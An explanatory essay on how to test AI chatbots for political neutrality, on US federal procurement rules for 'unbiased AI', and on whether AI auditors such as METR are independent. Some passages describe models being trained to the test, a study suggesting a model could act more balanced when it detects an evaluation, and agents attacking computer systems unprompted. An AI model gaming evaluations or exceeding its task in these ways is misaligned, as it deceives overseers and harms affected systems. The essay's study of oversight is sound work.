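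*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes an evaluation that avoids this confusion by setting a different standard for each kind of prompt. If a user asks for one side's case, writing it faithfully counts as neutral and refusing counts as a failure. If a user asks what the government should do, the model must present the views in a balanced way without steering the user toward one. If a question contains a false premise, the model must correct it without overcorrecting.

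A tester who combined these results into one score would have to decide how much each kind of request matters. A campaign that wants speeches would care most about paired prompts. Open questions probably matter more for a council chatbot, since most people who discussed the midterms with Claude wanted information.

### Training to the test

Once a test is well known, developers can train their models to do well on it. Stray and colleagues report that AI companies have been tuning their models to score better on neutrality evaluations. This tuning does some good if a model learns to write equally strong speeches for both sides. But if a developer trains only on paired requests, the model's score may rise while its answers to open questions stay as one-sided as before.

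Training a model on prompts similar to those in a test can change its score. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) generated 3,240 pairs of prompts modelled on Anthropic's public set and trained a small Llama model on politically slanted answers to them. The model's even-handedness score on Anthropic's own 1,350 pairs fell from 82.0 to 49.8 percent. The researchers trained another copy on the same answers, but labelled each one with its slant. This copy scored 64.8 percent when they labelled the test prompts "unbiased".

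The second copy had learned to adjust its slant to fit a description of what the evaluator wanted. A model that learned to recognise bias tests could likewise be more balanced during a test than in ordinary use. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers were trying to get good behaviour from flawed training data, and nobody trained the model to raise its score. Related Claude models also wrote the slanted answers and graded the results, which may have affected the figures.

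Publishing a test's prompts lets outsiders repeat it, but it also lets developers train on them. An auditor can reduce this problem by publishing old prompts and writing new ones of the same kind for each audit. Suppose a model scores 99 percent on the published prompts and 90 percent on the new ones. The new prompts may be harder, so the auditor should also give both sets to a model trained before the old prompts were published. If that model does equally well on both, the newer model's developer probably trained it on the published prompts, deliberately or by accident.

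### What a sound test would vary and publish

A sound test would vary the wording of each question, the apparent politics of the user, the kind of request and, for a model used in several languages, the language. It would also collect enough answers to support its conclusions. Amayuelas and colleagues found that ten prompts for each combination of model, topic and language were enough to show the overall pattern reliably, but not one model's position on one topic in one language.

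*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, offers a good way to check the grader. The researchers used a Claude model as the grader and tested no Anthropic models, so it never graded a model from its own company. They had a second company's model regrade everything, hid the countries' names in some of the answers, and asked two people to grade 50 pairs without seeing the AI scores. A test of party bias could hide party names in the same way. It could also include a few answers that people from both parties have already accepted as balanced, to see whether the grader rates them as balanced or as leaning to one side.

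The tester should publish the prompts once the audit is over, along with the system prompt, the models' answers and the grader's instructions. The results should include a margin of error and show which side each failure hurt. Törnberg and Schimmel also want audits to report how much a model's answers change with the asker's identity, because a model whose answers shift easily raises different concerns from one with a steady lean.

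Asking the council's chatbot 20 questions in ten wordings, from three kinds of resident and in two languages, would produce 1,200 answers, which an AI grader could easily handle. The auditor might find that the chatbot presents both sides in 90 percent of its answers to residents who say nothing about themselves, but in only 60 percent of its answers to those who mention that they vote Republican. To combine these figures into a single score, the auditor would have to decide whether to weight each group equally or by its size. Publishing the figures separately would leave that decision to the council.

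## What happens when a government defines neutrality?

The United States government is in much the same position as the council, because it wants to buy politically neutral chatbots and has to say what that means. President Trump gave a definition in July 2025. Officials have since turned it into a memo, three versions of a contract clause and a set of Pentagon templates, changing the wording at almost every step.

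### The order and its two principles

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

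The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode" political judgments in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order gives three examples of past failures. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first fault is inaccuracy, which the truth-seeking principle already covers. The second is unequal treatment, which paired prompts can detect, and only the third is purely a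 judgment about values.

### Neutrality, disclosure or viewpoint?

Suppose a vendor offers the Justice Department a chatbot with a system prompt that tells it to argue for moving police funding to social services. The department has to reject the chatbot if the second principle requires neutrality, but if the principle requires only disclosure, the vendor can sell the chatbot by showing users the prompt.

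The text supports both readings. The first part requires neutral tools, but the second lets a developer deliberately build in a political judgment if users can readily see it. The order also told the budget office to let vendors meet a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. This resembles what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency, which permits any slant the developer describes. On this reading, Gab could sell its conservative model Arya to an agency as long as it published Arya's instructions.

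The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further, because it limits the ban on encoding judgments to what a developer means to do. If a model picked up a left-wing lean from its training text without anyone intending it, the developer has not broken that ban, however one-sided the answers are. A developer that notices the lean and trains it away has to decide where the centre is, and a hostile official could call that an ideological judgment. Read strictly, the ban puts a developer that tries to be balanced at greater risk than a careless one, which its drafters are unlikely to have wanted.

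The case for calling it a viewpoint rule rests on DEI, the one dogma it names. The order's definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex, which people in either party can object to. But the definition also covers "incorporation" of concepts such as systemic racism, unconscious bias and transgenderism, which one camp is much more likely to accept than the other. Some of these concepts are also partly empirical. Researchers have sent employers matching job applications under typically Black and typically white names to compare callback rates. A model that summarised such research accurately would satisfy the first principle, but an official might say that it had incorporated the concept of unconscious bias and so violated the second.

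An official could still apply the general phrase "ideological dogmas" to both sides, including to a model that preached nationalism. But the order names no dogma from the right, so a vendor trying to guess what a federal buyer will object to would sensibly start by removing left-wing content, which would tilt its model to one side before anyone enforced the order.

### What vendors must document

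The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued its instructions on 11 December 2025 in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04). The memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". A memo cannot amend an executive order, so the order still includes that example, but officials who work from the memo will read a more even-handed rule.

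Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test results;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

A vendor could supply all four without ever having measured its model's political slant. Bias results are on a second, longer list of items that an agency may request if it wants more assurance, along with system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes a reseller has made. The Washington Examiner article *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* therefore overstates the requirement. For bias tests, the memo suggests paired prompts on political topics. Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

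The longer list also covers changes a developer made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. That would reveal changes made to suit Chinese censors, but also changes made to comply with European Union law or a state's anti-discrimination law.

Each agency judges compliance for itself. The memo contains no pass mark, test prompts or grading method, and it lets agencies adapt their requests to how they will use the model. It says, for example, that truth-seeking probably matters more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. This flexibility is sensible, but it allows one agency to accept a model that another rejects on the same evidence.

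Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. Hall likewise complained that developers mark their own work. The memo does not require an outside auditor. Six companies have promised the White House that they will use auditors, but those auditors will examine safety. Under the memo, agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

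### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, so its standard clauses apply to many vendors. The GSA published a draft AI clause, 552.239-7001, in March 2026, revised it in June and issued the final text at the end of September.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows both principles | Ensure that the model follows both principles | Make "reasonable efforts" towards factual accuracy and objectivity |
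| Dogma named | DEI | None | None |
| Government may suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Limit on the contractor's liability for removal costs | None | A percentage of contract value, set by the contracting officer | 25 percent of the affected order |

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), said contractors must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments. It dropped the order's exception for judgments that the user asked for or could readily see. GSA also reserved the right to test models with its own benchmarks and keep those benchmarks secret. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to the test, but it also prevents a contractor from checking whether the test is fair.

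The June draft was stricter about neutrality, although it relaxed much else. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, by three lawyers at Jenner & Block (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), calls neutrality the one area where GSA tightened its demands. Contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, so they could no longer excuse a failure by pointing to their supplier's ordinary commercial practice. GSA also listed ways a contractor might introduce ideology, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

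In return, contractors would gain some procedural protection. As Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains, GSA would have to give the contractor specific written notice of a violation and enough information to understand the finding. The contractor would owe removal costs only if it failed to fix the problem and the agency then ended the contract for that reason.

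GSA dropped most of the neutrality language after receiving more than 75 comments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). She thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually.

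Contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA has deleted the list of those principles. The government may also still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause doesn't define.

GSA's final clause softens the contractor's duty but gives the agency more discretion to suspend a model. The June draft let GSA suspend a model until the contractor dealt with the problem, while the final clause lets it suspend one at any time. On a $4 million order, a contractor whose contract ends for cause would owe at most $1 million in removal costs, but many vendors may worry more about losing the customer.

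The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its usual regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. As of October, GSA had set no dates for the formal rulemaking, so in December 2026 the clause is in force but provisional.

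Vendors may still meet the stricter wording elsewhere, because the executive order continues to require every agency to put both principles in its contracts. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October, in the form of three templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The office that needs the model uses the first to choose which documents to demand, the second lists what bidders should submit, and the third supplies contract language. John Tenaglia, who signed the guidance, said compliance with the principles was mandatory but each part of the department could tailor the wording to the context and risk. Two military commands could therefore buy the same model under different definitions of neutrality.

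### Objections from contractors

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms that criticised the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, made the most detailed objections to the draft's neutrality terms in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" are subjective terms with no testable criteria, so different contracting officers would enforce them differently. It asked GSA to supply such criteria or adopt an established evaluation method.

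The coalition also objected to an absolute duty of truthfulness, since every current model sometimes states falsehoods. An absolute duty of neutrality has the same problem, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model gives a slanted answer to 1 percent of political prompts and the government runs 200, there is about an 87 percent chance that at least one answer will be slanted (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A contractor that must "ensure" neutrality would then probably fail, even though its model is better balanced than most. A standard of reasonable efforts, or a published pass mark such as 95 percent, would avoid this.

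Many contractors do not make the models they sell. A firm that builds a benefits chatbot on another company's model controls the system prompt and the documents the chatbot consults, but not the training. The coalition wanted such firms to be liable only for faults connected to their own choices. This seems fair, but if the developer had no contract with the government, nobody would be answerable for a political lean that came from training.

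### Objections from civil rights and free-speech groups

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), a joint letter with other civil rights groups, accepts that stopping people from using AI as a partisan weapon is legitimate, but argues that the March draft's terms were too vague. Read literally, a ban on "ideological" judgments would cover the president's own "America First" platform, as well as free speech, due process and equality before the law.

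The letter's strongest argument is that some civil rights statutes require people to consider race or sex. Disparate impact analysis, for example, checks whether a rule that never mentions race still excludes far more people of one race than another. A chatbot reviewing a housing policy for an agency might have to do this analysis to give correct legal advice. A contractor that removed this analysis as DEI would have made the model less accurate.

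Another of the letter's arguments is based on a misreading. The letter says the neutrality rule was unenforceable because the draft did not require contractors to retrain their models, but the draft's sentence about retraining qualifies a separate rule about refusals.

The groups wanted GSA to replace the neutrality principle with a duty to comply with civil rights law. Legislators passed those laws and courts interpret them, so this standard would be much clearer than "ideological dogmas". But it would not remove politics. In their letter, the groups complain that the administration has tried to roll back disparate impact doctrine, and a conservative who opposes that doctrine could reasonably see the proposal as favouring the other side.

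Free-speech advocates worry about what officials might do with vague wording. Corynne McSherry, the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that testing models for bias is hard to criticise, but she worried that the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" could let the government label content it dislikes as ideological and refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for "political weaponization" than the drafts, but that an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall similarly criticises the administration's policy for giving no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, or on how to avoid sliding into government censorship.

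Conservatives have reasons to share this concern. A later Democratic administration could leave the clause unchanged, keep the right to test for unsolicited ideological content, and decide that scepticism about climate policy or a traditional view of marriage counts as ideology.

### The buyer's case

The order's defenders can reply that the government is a customer. A city can specify the colour of its buses without censoring bus makers, and an agency can ask for a chatbot that doesn't express political opinions. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace, but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. Americans generally expect civil servants to help the public without promoting a party, and can reasonably expect the same of the software civil servants use.

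The order also addressed a real problem. In the largest survey of how Americans see these models, both Democrats and Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in most of them. A government that ignored this would be asking conservative taxpayers to pay for tools they have some reason to distrust. The order was also more restrained than its title suggests. It told OMB to allow for technical limitations, avoid over-prescription, and let vendors comply in different ways. It also gave vendors a reasonable period to correct a fault before they owed anything.

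This is a good argument for requiring neutrality, but a weaker one for this particular requirement. A city that orders red buses can see whether they are red, but an agency that orders a neutral model needs a way to measure neutrality, and neither the order nor the memo specified one. A test based on paired prompts, or on equal approval from both camps, would have let contractors check in advance whether their models counted as neutral.

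The comparison with an ordinary purchase also holds only while the government's demands are limited to what it is buying. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). It held that the government could not make groups it funded to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because that condition reached beyond the programme it was paying for. A special system prompt for federal users would fall well within this limit. Demands about training data or fine-tuning might go beyond it, since developers usually sell the same underlying model to everyone, and a change made for one agency could alter the answers the public gets.

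### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also set limits that have nothing to do with left-right politics. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. GSA published its March draft after this dispute, which Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls a "very public breakup". The draft would have let the government use a model for any lawful purpose and barred the model from refusing on the basis of a company's "discretionary policies". Pullin and colleagues note that GSA removed both terms in June.

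On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

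Anthropic sees its limits as safety measures. The government argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Both positions depend on values, but neither is obviously partisan. Conservatives and liberals have each opposed mass surveillance, and a president of either party would dislike a contractor that could overrule a commander. The limits also concern what the buyer may do with the model, not how the model answers political questions, so a model could be even-handed on every such question and still refuse to select targets.

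The neutrality order makes a developer responsible for controlling its model's behaviour well enough to keep ideology out, but in the supply-chain case the government treated a developer's control over its model as a danger. A company could satisfy both policies by settling the model's behaviour before delivery and giving up any power to change it afterwards, but then it could not correct a political lean that an agency discovered later.

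### China's openly political standard

China requires providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" rather than be neutral. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they also must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The Communist Party promotes twelve core socialist values. They include democracy, freedom and equality as well as patriotism and harmony, so the list alone gives little indication of which answers are acceptable, and the party and its officials decide.

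China's testing requirements are much more specific than anything in the American rules. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, listed violations of core socialist values first among the risks. Developers had to assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it was not supposed to answer, and no more than 5 percent of another set that it was. The latter set included questions about China's political system and history, so a model could fail by refusing to discuss those subjects.

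A Chinese developer knows roughly what score its model needs, while an American contractor has to guess what an agency will call ideological. China's standard is more precise, but that doesn't make it fair, because the test measures how well a model follows one party's line.

The consequences also differ greatly. China's rules apply to services offered to the public, and those that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. The American order applies only to what federal agencies buy, so anyone else can use a model that fails its standard. American companies can also challenge the government in court, as Anthropic has done with mixed results. Because the order's stated standard is neutrality, a vendor can object that officials are enforcing it against only one side. That objection would be irrelevant in China, where the rule is meant to favour one side.

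## Are today's AI auditors politically independent?

The federal neutrality rules let a vendor test its own model for political slant, but for safety the government has asked for outside auditors. The six companies that promised to hire auditors did so in a voluntary agreement of September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). The accord also commits them to monitor risks and set up internal controls for the auditors to check. The companies must hire the auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and minimum standards for the controls are due a month later (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, December 2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has to settle those standards.

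Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

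### Four kinds of dependence

An auditor may depend on money from the company it audits. Its staff may have worked for that company, or have friends or spouses who work there. It may answer to a government that prefers a particular result. Its staff may also share the outlook of a movement, which makes some conclusions easier for them to believe than others.

These influences can bias audits in opposite directions. An auditor that needs a company's fees has a reason to be lenient, while one whose staff belong to a movement that fears AI may be too harsh. So when two critics call the same auditor compromised, one may mean that it is too lenient and the other that it is too harsh.

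American rules for auditing public companies deal mainly with money and personal ties. The Securities and Exchange Commission bars auditors from owning shares in a client, charging fees that depend on the result or auditing their own consulting work, although the client still pays the ordinary fee. It can also disqualify an auditor whose spouse holds a senior financial post at the client or who recently worked there. Friendship can also compromise an auditor's independence. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle charges that audit partners had become too close to executives at two clients, through a friendship in one case and a romance in the other.

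Those rules don't cover an accountant's politics, so a Democrat may audit a company that a Republican donor runs. Auditors who follow the *Government Auditing Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office writes for audits of public bodies and public money, must also look out for outside pressure, problems that arise from an audit office's place within the government, and their own political or ideological convictions. They may hold such convictions, but they must judge whether these threaten their objectivity and guard against any threat. An AI company that hires an auditor under the accord doesn't have to apply either set of rules.

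### The dispute over METR

The argument about who should audit AI became heated in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive proposed letting outsiders work inside every leading AI company. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the rate at which their models gain new abilities, partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

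A promise to slow down means little unless somebody can check it, so Amodei wanted each company to give "employee-like access" to outside evaluators. He named METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the incident, as an example. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this at once, regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

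Within days, administration officials were attacking both the calls for a slowdown and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said groups linked to the movement were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose demands for regulation could weaken the United States against its competitors.

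Some supporters of effective altruism disagree with the administration about whether AI development should slow down. The movement isn't a political party, and its supporters also pay for malaria prevention and campaign for farm animals. But an auditor from the movement could treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still hold a strong view on the dispute that the audit's findings will influence.

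An auditor can have a view about AI risk without distorting the results. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe are more likely to take a job looking for signs of one, just as people who worry about plane crashes may become crash investigators. The greater danger is that an organisation staffed only by such people will set a stricter pass mark than the public would, without noticing that it has made a choice.

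The movement that officials accuse of holding the AI industry back also helped to build two of its leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so its relationship with the industry is more complicated than Sacks's phrase suggests. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though neither Dario Amodei nor the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

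Critics of METR also objected to personal ties. Curi reported that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

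The reply about funding covers money but not friendships or outlook. The timing of Christiano's appointment better answers the complaint about the marriage, at least for the finished investigation. If the accountants' rules are a guide, the appointment matters more for any later work the same investigator does on OpenAI.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is weak on this last point, because a bank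 can't dismiss a supervisor whom the law has put there.

AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good reason for an auditor to hire former lab employees, but a weaker reason to let them examine their former employer, since someone who used to work at Google could examine Anthropic instead. The shortage of outsiders is partly a result of how the field was funded. Donors from one movement paid for much of it when few others were interested, so the available experts were likely to share some of that movement's concerns.

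### The AI Evaluator Forum

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, published an open letter on the conditions under which evaluators should work inside AI companies. One condition is that companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". In November, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticised the Forum in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubting that most of its own members qualify.

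Joe Bak-Coleman, an academic researcher, mapped the links between AI companies, charities connected to effective altruism and the Forum's members. METR's former chief operating officer, now a board member, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another Forum member, had worked at OpenAI, at a Georgetown research centre that received money from the effective altruism movement, and at one of the movement's philanthropies. In the general pattern Bak-Coleman describes, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move among all three. He allows for a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

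This is a more serious challenge to METR's answer about money than the officials' attacks were. An evaluator can refuse all money from labs and still rely on a donor who owns part of one. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a charity funded by investors in BP and Shell paid for the companies' environmental inspectors. He also links to a Cochrane review, which found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached conclusions favourable to the product about a third more often than other studies.

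The comparison is imperfect, however. A drug company that sponsors a trial of its own product pays the researchers directly and wants favorable results. The donors behind AI evaluators pay through a charity, and many give because they expect unfavorable results. The donors' investments and beliefs may therefore push an evaluator in opposite directions, and a map of who knows whom can't show which influence is stronger. In a field this small, such a map would also connect almost everyone.

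METR asks staff, in its conflict-of-interest policy, to imagine publishing every potential conflict in full and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR wrote that test for the people working on a particular assessment, but Bak-Coleman applies it to the whole network of donors and careers. His use is stricter than METR intended, but fair for a group that asks the public to accept its members as independent. He thinks perceived independence matters as well as actual influence, and a report that half its readers dismiss is of limited use even if its findings are all correct.

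### What METR said about Anthropic

One way to judge METR's independence is to read what it has published about Anthropic, the company that proposed it. In October 2026, three METR reviewers examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented it.

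They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Two other METR reviews of Anthropic show a similar pattern. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

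These reviews are evidence against the idea that METR approves whatever Anthropic writes. Their strength as evidence depends on how often a compromised auditor would publish the same criticism. Suppose a reader thinks METR is as likely to be compromised as independent, and would expect a review this critical from 80 percent of independent auditors and 40 percent of compromised ones, since even a compromised auditor needs to look credible. Reading one such review should raise the reader's confidence that METR is independent from 50 percent to 67 percent. A second would raise it to 80 percent if it were entirely separate evidence, but it should count for less because it comes from the same organisation reviewing the same company.

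The October verdict also partly matches what each group of critics predicted. Critics who think METR is too close to Anthropic can point out that it accepted the conclusion that risk was low, while those who think METR is part of an alarmist movement can point out that it still criticized the evidence. The verdict fits the second view less well, because an auditor determined to frighten the public could easily have called the risk high.

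The conditions of METR's October review weaken the evidence further. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions, so the published criticism is genuine. But when a company can veto publication, the public can't conclude that nobody wrote a harsher review just because none was published. The reviewers also described this one as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

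METR can now see much more. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic soon used that power to redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on redacted material.

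Anthropic's reason is sensible, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But readers who can't inspect the evidence have to trust METR's judgment, so its friendships and outlook matter more.

### Government testers

A government auditor doesn't need a company's money and, unlike METR, it answers at least indirectly to voters. The United States already has a testing body in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan, first reported by The Information in October, to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

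In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the story, also describes a weak institution with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director. The centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

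Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's decisions, or tone down its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The president has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and a tester who found signs of that danger would have to report them to people who work for him.

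The pressure might not always favour companies. The same administration has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic might worry about harsh treatment while a company on better terms with the White House hopes for leniency. A later president who wanted to slow AI down would have the same influence over the staff. Still, the account of informal reporting comes from anonymous sources, and no public evidence shows that the White House has altered a finding. Outsiders cannot look for such evidence while the centre publishes nothing.

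### Commercial auditors and rival labs

Accounting, consulting and cybersecurity firms have no obvious position on whether AI threatens humanity, which makes them attractive to people who distrust both METR and the White House. But the companies they audit would pay them. A firm that gives a bad report may lose the customer, and its competitors may notice that leniency attracts business.

Desai thinks professional rules can control this. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, apply defined criteria, submit their work to independent review and state what they did not examine. For instance, an assessor who helped design a company's safety controls shouldn't judge them. Financial auditing has long used such rules, and they make misconduct harder, but the client still chooses and pays the assessor.

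Commercial firms may also be less able to find the most serious problems. Desai says her profession knows how to evaluate governance and controls, while technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, but she concedes that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Eric Syphard, who heads AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients but earns most of its revenue from the US government. A firm like that could depend on both the government and the company it audits.

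Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Rivals have the expertise and no wish to flatter each other. But a lab would have a reason to find faults if reporting them could delay a competitor's release, and few companies would show a competitor their training methods.

### Whom OpenAI chose

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and chose none of these alternatives. The four are METR; Transluce; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them good choices but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White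 House accord.

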